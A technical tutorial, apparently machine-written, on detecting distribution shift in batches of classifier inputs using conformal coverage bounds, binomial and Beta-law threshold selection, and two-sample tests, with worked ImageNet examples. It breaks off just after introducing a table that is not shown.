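# Detecting distribution shift in a batch of inputs with conformal coverage bounds

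## The detection problem and the ideas it uses

Distribution shift is a change between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data it receives once deployed. A model that was accurate on the old data may not be accurate on the new, so operators monitor the inputs. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) lists retraining the model, gathering more data and bringing in a human reviewer as possible responses to an alarm.

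Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Its operator has kept a *reference sample* of $n = 10{,}000$ photographs from the testing period, none of which the model saw in training. Today a *batch* of $m = 100$ new photographs arrives. They have no labels, and nobody will check the model's predictions on them. The operator wants to know whether the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference sample.

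In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) treat the reference sample as drawn from a distribution $P$ and the unlabelled batch as drawn from a distribution $Q$. The *null hypothesis* is that $P = Q$, and a detector checks the batch for evidence against it. If it finds none, $P$ and $Q$ may still differ, because the batch may be too small to show the difference.

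### Scores, thresholds and coverage

A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so comparing two collections of photographs directly is hard. Most detectors therefore reduce each input to a *score*, a single number. A common choice is the classifier's confidence, which is the largest probability it assigns to any category. The operator has to fix how the score is computed before using the reference sample. If the classifier had trained on the reference photographs, its confidence on them would probably be high, and an ordinary batch would look worse by comparison.

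A *threshold* $\theta$ turns the score into a yes or a no: an input passes if its score is at least $\theta$. *Acceptance coverage* is the share of inputs that pass,

$$\hat c(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\text{inputs in the batch with score} \ge \theta\},$$

with $n$ in place of $m$ for the reference sample. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 stored photographs pass a threshold of 0.7, and that 71 of today's 100 do. Acceptance coverage was 80% and is now 71%. Some of that gap could be luck, so the operator needs a *coverage bound*: a limit, computed from the reference sample, that coverage should respect with a stated probability if nothing has changed. A batch whose coverage falls on the wrong side of the bound commits a *violation*.

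The word "coverage" has another use in conformal prediction, a family of methods that give each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) illustrate these methods in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They set aside about 500 labelled images and score each one as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. They then find a threshold that roughly 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new image, they score every class the same way and include in the set those at or below the threshold. If no scores tie, the set contains the true class with probability between 90% and about 90.2%. The gap between these bounds is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of images set aside. *Label coverage* is the share of inputs whose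 true label lies in the set. It can't be computed for today's batch because the batch has no labels, whereas acceptance coverage can be computed without them.

A detector's *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it reports a shift when there is none. Operators usually fix a tolerable rate in advance, often 5%, which at one batch a day means about 18 false alarms in a year without shifts. The detector's *power* is the probability that it reports a shift that is present. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, but it is useless because its power is also zero. Power depends on the shift, the score and the size of the batch.

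### What a batch can show that one input cannot

Suppose that the model's confidence averages 0.85 on the reference photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a smudge on the lens lowers every confidence by 0.05. A single photograph with a confidence of 0.80 is not unusual, because it is only a third of a standard deviation below the old average. The average of 100 independent confidences varies far less, with a standard deviation of $0.15/\sqrt{100} = 0.015$, so a drop of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations. If we use the normal approximation and treat the old average as known exactly, an unshifted batch would have an average that low about four times in 10,000. With only ten photographs, the same drop would be just over one standard deviation, and about one unshifted batch in seven would have an average that low.

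*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in January the figure rises to 5%. No single positive prediction is unusual, because the model has produced them all along, but a group of 1,000 patients now has about 50 positives instead of about one.

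Running an outlier detector on each image separately can miss this kind of change, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues stress. Batch tests can miss the opposite case, in which a handful of photographs are bizarre and the rest are normal, because the average hardly moves. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated shifts that altered different fractions of the images. With 100 images, their best detector caught 64% of the shifts that altered every image but 25% of those that altered one image in ten. They suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a few images change. A batch alarm also doesn't identify the images responsible.

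### Exchangeability and the conformal p-value

The normal approximation above is convenient, but confidences are not normally distributed, and an operator may not want to guess their distribution. Methods based on ranks avoid this guess and assume exchangeability instead. Random variables are *exchangeable* when every reordering of them has the same joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pile, even though these are not independent.

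In the running example, if all the photographs are independent draws and $P = Q$, then the 10,100 scores are exchangeable, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which 100 arrived today. Exchangeability can also fail without any lasting change in the source. If today's 100 photographs are consecutive frames from one minute of video, they are nearly identical, so their scores cluster in a way that independent reference scores do not. A detector may then raise an alarm even though the distribution of the camera's photographs over a year has not changed.

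The *conformal p-value* measures how low a new score ranks among the reference scores. When low scores are the suspicious ones, the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

Take five reference scores: 0.62, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97. A new score can fall into any of six gaps.

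| New score | Reference scores at or below it | Conformal p-value |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.62 | 0 | 1/6 |
| between 0.62 and 0.74 | 1 | 2/6 |
| between 0.74 and 0.81 | 2 | 3/6 |
| between 0.81 and 0.90 | 3 | 4/6 |
| between 0.90 and 0.97 | 4 | 5/6 |
| above 0.97 | 5 | 1 |

Six different numbers can be arranged in $6! = 720$ orders, and exchangeability makes all the orders equally likely. The new score is lowest in $5! = 120$ of them, second-lowest in another 120, and so on. Each rank therefore has probability $120/720 = 1/6$, whatever the distribution of the scores. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the same counting proof for any number of scores. So when there is no shift, a p-value of 1/6 or less occurs one time in six, a p-value of 2/6 or less two times in six, and so on. Ties only make small p-values rarer, so they don't increase the rate of false alarms.

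Five reference scores can never produce a p-value below 1/6. To reach 0.05 an operator needs at least 19.

The probability of 1/6, however, is an average over reference samples as well as over new scores. For these particular five scores, the chance that a new score lands below 0.62 is the share of $P$ below 0.62, which may be 5% or 30%. Bates and colleagues point out that an operator with an unlucky reference sample can therefore get too many small p-values for as long as that sample stays in use. The p-values within one batch are also dependent because they all share the same reference scores, which makes it harder to merge 100 of them into one verdict.

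### Covariate, label and concept shift

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is its true label. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input, stays the same, for example when a camera moves to a darker street. In *label shift*, the label frequencies $p(y)$ change while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, for example when an outbreak makes pneumonia more common but the X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same as before. In *concept shift*, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, for example when the operator's company starts counting electric scooters as vehicles.

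These categories overlap. Lipton and colleagues observe that the same cough indicates pneumonia more often during an epidemic, so label shift can also change $p(y \mid x)$. A detector without labels can only detect shifts that change $p(x)$. If the company redefines "vehicle" and the photographs stay the same, no method that uses only the photographs can detect the change. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) therefore uses scores computed from the inputs alone to detect covariate shift, and scores that also use the label to detect concept shift.

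### The standard two-sample tests

Statisticians compared samples long before anyone deployed a neural network, and three of their tests recur as alternatives to coverage methods.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) compares two samples using each sample's curve $F(v)$, the share of its scores at or below $v$. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves, $\sup_v |F_{\text{ref}}(v) - F_{\text{batch}}(v)|$. Since the share of scores above $v$ is one minus $F(v)$, this gap is also the largest difference in acceptance coverage over all thresholds.

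The *rank-sum test*, or Mann–Whitney test, pairs every batch score with every reference score and counts how often the batch score is higher. Without a shift, this happens in about half the pairs. The test is good at detecting a general drop in confidence, but it can miss a change in spread that raises some scores and lowers as many others.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) also handles whole vectors, such as the full list of class probabilities. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and it compares similarity within each sample with similarity across them:

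$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{average } k \text{ within reference} + \text{average } k \text{ within batch} - 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ across}.$$

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits the measure to Gretton and colleagues (2012). The computation it requires grows with the number of pairs of inputs, and 10,100 inputs form about 51 million pairs. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) is one attempt to reduce this computation.

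A permutation test can set the cut-off for each of the three statistics. The operator pools the 10,100 scores, then repeatedly draws 100 at random without replacement as a mock batch and recomputes the statistic, say 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of mock statistics at least as large as the real one, divided by 1,000. Without the added one, the p-value could be exactly zero even when nothing has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its nominal level for any exchangeable data, at any sample size.

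### Black-box shift detection

An earlier approach, and the main one Bar-Shalom and colleagues compare their coverage method against, is to run such tests on a model's outputs instead of its inputs. Lipton and colleagues called this *black-box shift detection*. They showed that under label shift, if the training data contain every class that now occurs and the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class) is invertible, the label frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the model's predictions have changed. The operator can then compare two lists of predictions and ignore the pixels. The model does not have to be accurate, although a more accurate one gives the test more power.

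Label shift is a strong assumption, and Rabanser and colleagues tried the method without it. They altered MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) by adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes and removing images from one class, then compared several ways of condensing an image before testing. The most successful approach ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten class probabilities and reported a shift if the smallest p-value fell below $0.05/10$. Dividing by the number of tests is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

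Across all the simulated shifts, this detector found 19% with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it found 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. Each figure comes from only five random splits of the data, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 82% and 14% is large enough to be meaningful.

Such tests use the whole reference sample again for every new batch. Coverage methods process it once, during fitting, and then keep only some thresholds and bounds. Coverage-Based Detection (CBD), developed by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, averages a batch's coverage shortfalls over ten thresholds. It derives from selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low.

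*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) still recommends the older two-sample tests as the foundation for monitoring medical AI. It calls the signal from conformal methods blunt, partly because the signal appears only after prediction sets have grown and partly because it does not separate covariate shift from concept shift. The first objection does not apply to detectors that work directly on scores. The second applies to those detectors and equally to a KS test on unlabelled confidences.

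### Two meanings of "selection"

The word "selection" has two senses in this literature. In the work of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a selection function accepts the inputs whose confidence reaches a threshold, and the model answers "don't know" on the rest. Acceptance coverage is the share of inputs accepted, which is 71 out of 100 in the running example.

In other work, selection means picking out individual inputs by their conformal p-values while limiting the expected share of wrong picks, an approach usually called *conformal selection*. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions two purposes, finding outliers and finding cases with a desirable label. When the targets are outliers, the quantity to limit is the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of ordinary inputs among those flagged. The Python package nonconform, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), has a function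 named "select" that does this with a procedure in the style of Benjamini and Hochberg. Applied to today's photographs, it might return four suspicious images. High confidence counts against picking a photograph here, although it gets a photograph selected in the other sense.

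## Fitting a threshold and its coverage bound on reference data

In the running example, 8,000 of the 10,000 reference photographs pass a confidence threshold of 0.7, so the observed acceptance coverage is 80%. The true acceptance coverage, $c(\theta)$, is the probability that a new photograph from $P$ passes, and it could be a little higher or lower. Before deciding that a batch's coverage is too low, an operator needs to know how low the true coverage could be.

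Bar-Shalom and colleagues answer this with an algorithm called *selection with guaranteed coverage* (SGC). The operator gives it a target coverage, and it returns a threshold and a lower bound on the true coverage at that threshold. CBD runs SGC on the same reference sample once for each of ten targets.

### The binomial bound for one threshold

Suppose first that the operator chose 0.7 before looking at the reference sample. Each reference photograph then passes independently with probability $c(\theta)$, so the number that pass, $a$, follows a binomial distribution. To find a lower bound, we try out candidate values $b$ for the true coverage. If $b$ were 75%, a count of 8,000 or more would be more than eleven standard deviations too high, so we can rule that value out. We then raise $b$ until the probability of such a high count reaches a small tolerance $\delta$:

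$$b_{\text{exact}} = \min\Big\{b : \sum_{j=a}^{n} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound on coverage is about 79.1%. At most one reference sample in a hundred produces a bound above the true coverage.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends it for reporting a classifier's error rate and shows that simpler formulas give looser bounds. For 38 errors in 100 examples, at 90% confidence, the exact calculation puts the true error rate between 0.30 and 0.47, while a common square-root approximation gives 0.26 to 0.50.

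Lemma 4.1 of the SGC paper adapts Langford's argument by counting accepted inputs instead of errors. In the notation used here, it defines

$$b^*(n, n\hat c, \delta) = \min\Big\{b : \sum_{j=0}^{n\hat c} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} \le 1-\delta\Big\}$$

and states that $\Pr\{c(\theta) < b^*\} < \delta$. Here $n\hat c$ is the number of reference inputs that pass, which is $a$ again. The formula is almost the exact bound, but it waits until the probability of *more than* $a$ passes reaches $\delta$, where the exact bound waits for *at least* $a$.

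### Searching for the threshold

The operator usually starts from a target coverage $c^*$, such as 50%, and needs a threshold to go with it. SGC finds one by binary search:

1. Sort the reference inputs by score, lowest first. The search range runs from rank 1 to rank $n$.
2. Take the middle rank $z$, rounding up, and use the $z$-th lowest score as the threshold.
3. Compute the observed coverage at that threshold and the lower bound from Lemma 4.1. In place of $\delta$, use $\delta/K$, where $K = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ is the number of steps in the search.
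4. If the bound is at or below $c^*$, the threshold is too strict, so $z$ becomes the top of the range. Otherwise $z$ becomes the bottom.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ steps, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues fit their detectors on 49,000 ImageNet images with $\delta = 0.01$. This gives $K = 16$ and a tolerance of 0.000625 per step. With a target of 50%, the search begins as follows.

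| Step | Rank tried | Observed coverage | Lower bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,501 | 50.0% | 49.3% | lower the threshold |
| 2 | 12,251 | 75.0% | 74.4% | raise it |
| 3 | 18,376 | 62.5% | 61.8% | raise it |
| 4 | 21,439 | 56.2% | 55.5% | raise it |

The search ends at a threshold that about 50.7% of the reference images pass, and the bound there is 50% to within roughly one part in 49,000. It may fall just under or just over the target. Bar-Shalom and colleagues remark that the targets and the returned bounds are essentially identical in their plots. To be confident of covering half of $P$, SGC therefore sets a threshold that accepts slightly more than half of the reference sample. This safety margin is also why, in the example they plot, an unshifted batch of 1,000 images has coverage slightly above every bound.

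By Theorem 4.2, all $K$ bounds computed along the way hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. This follows from a union bound, because if each of the $K$ bounds fails with probability below $\delta/K$, the chance that any of them fails is below $\delta$.

### The labelled forerunner

The search comes from *selection with guaranteed risk*, an algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Its original purpose was to make a classifier decline to answer often enough to keep its error rate on the remaining inputs below a chosen level $r^*$. The algorithm runs the same binary search over sorted confidences. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted inputs and computes a binomial upper bound on the error rate, using a lemma that Geifman and El-Yaniv credit to Gascuel and Caraux (1992). If the bound is below $r^*$, it lowers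 the threshold to accept more inputs; otherwise it raises the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with a target error of 1%, the classifier answered about 79% of the held-out images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues point out that the risk bound could also detect shifts, but the operator would need the true labels of each new batch to count how many accepted inputs were misclassified. Counting all accepted inputs instead removes that need.

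### The upper bound

A lower bound catches batches in which too few inputs pass. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe the opposite case in an appendix. Their algorithm SGC-UP uses the bound

$$b^*_{\text{up}} = \min\Big\{b : \sum_{j=0}^{n\hat c} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} \le \delta\Big\},$$

which is the smallest coverage that would make a count as low as the observed one improbable. For 8,000 passes out of 10,000 and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 80.9%. The search is the same apart from the bound it compares with $c^*$, and a matching theorem says that all $K$ upper bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

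Coverage above an upper bound indicates that the model has become more confident than it was on the reference sample. None of the shifts in the paper's experiments had this effect, so its main text omits the upper-bound algorithm. But it can happen in practice. For example, if a camera starts sending mostly blank frames and the classifier labels them with high confidence, a detector with only lower bounds may miss the shift.

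### Coverage when the threshold is a reference score

The binomial argument applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but SGC picks its thresholds from the reference scores. This changes which quantity is random. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the true coverage is fixed and the observed coverage varies from sample to sample. If the threshold is instead the 2,001st lowest of 10,000 reference scores, the observed coverage is always exactly 80% when no scores tie, but the true coverage varies because each sample gives a different threshold.

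The proof of Theorem 4.2 conditions on the threshold having some value $\theta'$ and then applies Lemma 4.1 as though $\theta'$ were independent of the sample. But once we know that $\theta'$ is the score at a given rank, the number of passes is fixed rather than binomial.

We can justify the coverage bound with an argument from conformal prediction. Suppose the scores are independent and have no ties, and we accept inputs scoring at least the $r$-th lowest reference score. Then $a = n-r+1$ of the $n$ reference inputs pass. For each reference score, let $G_i$ be the share of $P$ that scores at least as high. For instance, a score at the 90th percentile of $P$ has a $G_i$ of 0.1. These $n$ numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

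High scores have small values of $G_i$, so the threshold, which has the $a$-th highest score, has the $a$-th smallest $G_i$. That value is the true coverage $C$. It is at most $b$ exactly when at least $a$ of the $n$ uniform numbers are at most $b$, and each of them is at most $b$ with probability $b$. Hence

$$\Pr(C \le b) = \sum_{j=a}^{n} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j}.$$

The distribution with this formula is the Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $n-a+1$, so

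$$C \sim \text{Beta}(n-r+1,\; r).$$

The Beta distribution has mean $a/(n+1)$, slightly below the observed coverage $a/n$. The definition of $b_{\text{exact}}$ uses the same sum. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, so this bound is the $\delta$-quantile of the Beta distribution. The bound is the same whether the operator fixes the threshold and lets the count vary or fixes the rank and lets the threshold vary.

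The five reference scores from the previous section are 0.62, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97. If the operator accepts every input that scores at least 0.74, the second-lowest score, four of the five pass and the observed coverage is 80%. The true coverage follows a Beta(4, 2) distribution with a mean of two-thirds. Its 5% quantile is 0.343, so with five scores the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 34% of new inputs will pass.

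*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 reference scores, where the true coverage of the usual 90% conformal threshold has a Beta(28, 3) distribution. The average coverage meets the target, but about 15% of reference samples produce a threshold with true coverage below 85%, and about 4% produce one below 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of the coverage as $c(1-c)/(n+2)$ for $n$ scores and mean coverage $c$, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as much data.

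The Beta law is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces it to a 1941 paper by Wilks on *tolerance regions*, which contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated probability. Hulsman also shows that two recent ways of fitting a prediction set give the same threshold. One takes a quantile of the scores, as in conformal prediction, and the other searches for a threshold at which a binomial upper bound on the miss rate is low enough. The proof concerns label coverage, but it uses only scores and ranks, so it also applies to acceptance coverage.

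### Two consequences for SGC

The two conclusions below follow from the Beta law, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not draw them. The derivation is new, and its steps are shown so that readers can check them.

**The search needs no correction.** Without ties, exactly $n-z+1$ reference inputs pass the threshold at rank $z$, so the bound at that step depends only on $n$, $z$ and $\delta/K$. The next move depends only on whether this bound exceeds $c^*$. The values $n = 49{,}000$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $c^* = 0.5$ therefore determine all sixteen ranks, including the final one, regardless of the scores. Since the final rank is fixed in advance, only its bound needs to hold, and the tolerance can be $\delta$ instead of $\delta/16$.

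In guaranteed-risk selection, by contrast, the labels determine how many errors appear at each step, and the error count determines where the search goes next. The final threshold therefore depends on the data, and the method has to allow for this.

A normal approximation shows how much a larger tolerance narrows the gap between the observed coverage and its lower bound. With 49,000 reference images and coverage near 0.5, the standard deviation of the coverage is $\sqrt{0.25/49{,}000} \approx 0.00226$. A tolerance of 0.000625 corresponds to 3.23 standard deviations, a gap of about 0.0073, or 357 images. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, a gap of about 0.0053, or 257 images. The gaps are larger for smaller reference samples.

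| Reference size $n$ | Search steps $K$ | Gap with $\delta/K$ | Gap with $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 49,000 | 16 | 0.0073 | 0.0053 |

All the gaps are for $\delta = 0.01$ and an observed coverage of 0.5. They shrink as coverage approaches 0 or 1. At a coverage of 0.9, the gap for 49,000 images with the correction is about 0.0044.

The operator can also skip the search and take the highest rank $r$ for which the $\delta$-quantile of Beta$(n-r+1, r)$ is at least $c^*$. Angelopoulos and colleagues give essentially the same procedure for label coverage. They run the ordinary conformal method at a level slightly stricter than the target, chosen so that the Beta distribution puts probability $\delta$ below the target.

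The one reason to keep some correction is that CBD uses ten thresholds, and Theorem 4.2 covers only the steps of a single search. If each of the ten bounds can fail with probability 1%, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%. The division by 16 keeps that chance below 1%, although it was meant to correct for the search steps.

The sum in Lemma 4.1 has one term too many. It runs to $n\hat c$ but should stop at $n\hat c - 1$, because the exact lower bound requires the probability of at least $a$ passes to reach $\delta$. The preprint by Bar-Shalom and colleagues has the same limit, so the error probably didn't come from typesetting the conference version. It likely comes from Langford, whose upper bound on the error rate is exact but whose lower bound, described there as completely symmetric, has the same extra term. The upper bound in SGC-UP is correct as printed.

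The extra term makes the lower bound too high. The printed formula returns the $\delta$-quantile of Beta$(a+1, n-a)$ instead of Beta$(a, n-a+1)$, whose mean is lower by $1/(n+1)$. For 49,000 images, this raises the bound by about 0.00002 and the failure probability of each bound from 0.000625 to about 0.000645. Neither change could affect the published experiments.

The error is serious on tiny samples. With the five scores above, four passes and $\delta = 0.05$, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.549, while the exact bound is 0.343. A Beta(4, 2) variable falls below 0.549 about 26% of the time, so the nominal 5% risk is actually about 26%. The formula also fails in two extreme cases. If every reference input passes, the sum equals one for every $b$ and the equation has no solution. If the threshold is so high that nothing from $P$ can ever pass, the formula still returns a bound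 above zero, which is always wrong.

Anyone implementing SGC can fix this by either stopping the sum one term earlier or counting only the reference inputs that score strictly above the threshold. In the second case the count is $n-r$, and the printed formula returns the correct quantile, that of Beta$(n-r+1, r)$.

### What the bound assumes

The operator must fix the score before using the reference sample, which rules out both training on those inputs and trying several scores on them to keep the one with the most convenient result. The bound holds for any score fixed beforehand, including a poor one. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use one minus the entropy of the predicted probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. Rescaling a score doesn't affect the result if the inputs stay in the same order, because the calculation uses only their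 ranks.

The bound assumes that the reference photographs are independent, and it can fail much more often when they are not. If the 10,000 stored photographs are really 100 bursts of 100 nearly identical frames, they carry about as much information as 100 independent photographs. At 80% coverage, the standard deviation of the coverage is then about 0.04 instead of 0.004. A bound calculated for 10,000 independent photographs allows for a deviation of only 0.009, so it would fail about 40% of the time instead of 1%. Ramos and colleagues distinguish this problem from a shift in the new data. Dependence among the reference scores changes the Beta law itself, whereas a shift changes the coverage that each threshold gives without changing the distribution of the threshold.

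Exchangeability is enough for conformal p-values, and in a limited sense it is also enough for the coverage bound. Ramos and colleagues credit Marques F. (2025) with showing that, when the new scores are exchangeable with the reference scores, the share of new inputs that pass converges to a value with the same Beta distribution. But Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that exchangeability alone does not make the quantiles of the reference sample settle near the true ones. Without independence, there is no general guarantee about the probability that the next input passes, given the reference sample.

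Ties are common because a very confident network may output a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. If the threshold falls on a tied score, every input with that score passes, and the true coverage tends to be higher than the Beta law predicts. A lower bound based on the rank, with $n-r+1$ as the count, therefore remains valid, but an upper bound based on the rank can fail. For example, if all inputs had the same score, true coverage at the middle rank would be 100%, but the upper bound would be close to 50%.

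SGC computes its bounds from the observed coverage, which includes all tied inputs. With ties, the number of covered inputs depends on the data, and the path of the search may too, so the argument for dropping the correction no longer applies. The operator can make it apply again by attaching a random number to every input, in the reference sample and in each new batch, and using these numbers to break ties. The Beta law then holds exactly for this randomised rule.

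Even when all these conditions hold, the bound is a lower bound on coverage over the whole distribution $P$, so the coverage of a batch of 100 photographs can fall below it by chance.

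## How much coverage varies between unshifted batches

A coverage bound limits the true coverage, but CBD compares it with the coverage of one batch. Bar-Shalom and colleagues count a violation whenever the batch's coverage is at or below the bound. With batches of the sizes they test, a third or more of unshifted batches violate the bound at the middle threshold, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues expect an unshifted batch to respect all ten bounds.

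### Unshifted batches below the bound

SGC fitted a threshold on 49,000 ImageNet images, with an observed coverage of about 50.7% and a bound of about 50%. If the true coverage is also 50.7%, an average of 50.7 images pass the threshold in an unshifted batch of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The bound corresponds to 50 passing images, less than one below the average.

| Batch size $m$ | Average passes | Passes at the bound | Unshifted batches at or below the bound |
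|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.07 | 5 | 61% |
| 100 | 50.7 | 50 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 507 | 500 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 5,073 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 49,000 | 24,858 | 24,500 | 1% |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not report these rates. They were calculated using a normal approximation with a half-count correction, allowing for some error in the 50.7% estimate. The rates apply if the bound is exactly 50% or slightly above. If it is slightly below, a batch with exactly half its images passing does not count as a violation, and the first three rates drop to about 36%, 40% and 31%.

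The experiments used batches of 10 to 1,000 images. A batch would have to be about as large as the reference sample to bring the violation rate down to 1%. The unshifted batch of 1,000 that Bar-Shalom and colleagues plot satisfies every bound, but only about two in three unshifted batches of that size would satisfy the bound at the middle threshold.

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, found the same gap for label coverage by simulating a million reference samples of 500 scores each, with batches of 100 and a coverage target of 90%. At the chosen threshold, true coverage was below the target for only 0.5% of reference samples, but batch coverage was below it about 9.5% of the time.

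### The exact distribution of the number of passes

To test a batch for shift, an operator needs to know how the number of passes is distributed when nothing has changed. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives this distribution from exchangeability alone, by adding the batch's scores one at a time and tracking their ranks.

Let the threshold be the $r$-th lowest of $n$ reference scores, with no ties, so that $a = n-r+1$ reference inputs pass. The reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ intervals, $a$ of them above the threshold. The first batch score is equally likely to land in any interval, so it passes with probability $a/(n+1)$.

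Suppose the first batch score passes. There are now $n+1$ scores and $n+2$ gaps, of which $a+1$ are above the threshold. By exchangeability, the next score is equally likely to land in any gap, whatever the order of the earlier scores. The second batch score therefore passes with probability $(a+1)/(n+2)$, slightly more than before. If the first score had failed, the probability would have been $a/(n+2)$, slightly less than before.

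In general, if $k$ of the first $j$ batch scores have passed, the next one passes with probability

$$\frac{a+k}{n+1+j}.$$

To get the probability of a particular sequence of passes and failures, we multiply these fractions. The order of the passes only rearranges the factors in the numerator, so every sequence with $k$ passes has the same probability. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ such sequences, and the number of passes $N$ satisfies

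$$\Pr(N = k) = \binom{m}{k}\,\frac{a(a+1)\cdots(a+k-1)\;\times\; r(r+1)\cdots(r+m-k-1)}{(n+1)(n+2)\cdots(n+m)}.$$

This is the *Beta-Binomial* distribution with parameters $m$, $a$ and $r$. Angelopoulos and Bates derive it differently. The reference sample fixes a true coverage, which has the Beta$(a, r)$ distribution from the previous section. Given that coverage, the number of passes in the batch is binomial. The ranking argument does not need the scores to be independent.

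The process is the same as drawing from a *Pólya urn* that starts with $a$ white balls and $r$ black ones. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) uses a larger urn with $n+1$ colours, one for each gap. Its draws give the joint distribution of all the conformal p-values in a batch, and relabelling each colour as white or black gives Marques F.'s urn.

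Marques F. proved the theorem for label coverage, but the proof uses only ranks, so the theorem also holds for acceptance coverage. Hulsman shows that tied scores can only raise the true coverage, so when scores are tied, an alarm for low coverage goes off no more often than the formula indicates.

### An example with three photographs

For example, a detector with nine reference scores accepts any score at or above the lowest and tests a batch of three inputs, so $n = 9$, $r = 1$ and $a = 9$. All nine reference inputs pass, but a new input passes with probability 9/10, because one of the ten gaps is below the threshold. The denominator is $10 \times 11 \times 12 = 1{,}320$.

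| Passes | Sequences × product | Chances out of 1,320 | Beta-Binomial | Binomial with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times (1\cdot 2\cdot 3)$ | 6 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | $3 \times (9\cdot 1\cdot 2)$ | 54 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | $3 \times (9\cdot 10\cdot 1)$ | 270 | 20.5% | 24.3% |
| 3 | $1 \times (9\cdot 10\cdot 11)$ | 990 | 75.0% | 72.9% |

A detector that raises an alarm at one pass or fewer has a false-alarm rate of $60/1{,}320$, or 4.5%, compared with 2.8% under the plain binomial.

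Both distributions average 2.7 passes. The binomial is too narrow because it fixes the true coverage at exactly 90%. With only nine reference scores, the lowest one, which sets the threshold, can easily be too high. The true coverage is below 80% with probability $0.8^9$, or about 13%. For those reference samples, a batch with one pass or none is much more common than at 90% coverage.

### Critical counts

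The *critical count* is the highest number of passes at which the detector raises an alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the operator picks the largest $k$ for which $\Pr(N \le k) \le 0.05$. The actual rate is usually below 5% because the number of passes is a whole number, so only certain rates are available. In the example with three photographs, these are 0.5%, 4.5% and then 25%.

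In the running example, the threshold is the 2,001st lowest of the 10,000 reference scores, a rank fixed in advance. The critical count for a batch of 100 is 72, and the false-alarm rate is about 3.5%. If 71 of today's photographs pass, the detector raises an alarm. An unshifted batch has 71 or fewer passes about 2% of the time.

With a smaller reference sample, the plain binomial can give the wrong critical count. The table is for batches of 100 and an average coverage of 80%. The binomial with $p = 0.8$ gives a critical count of 72 and a false-alarm rate of 3.4%.

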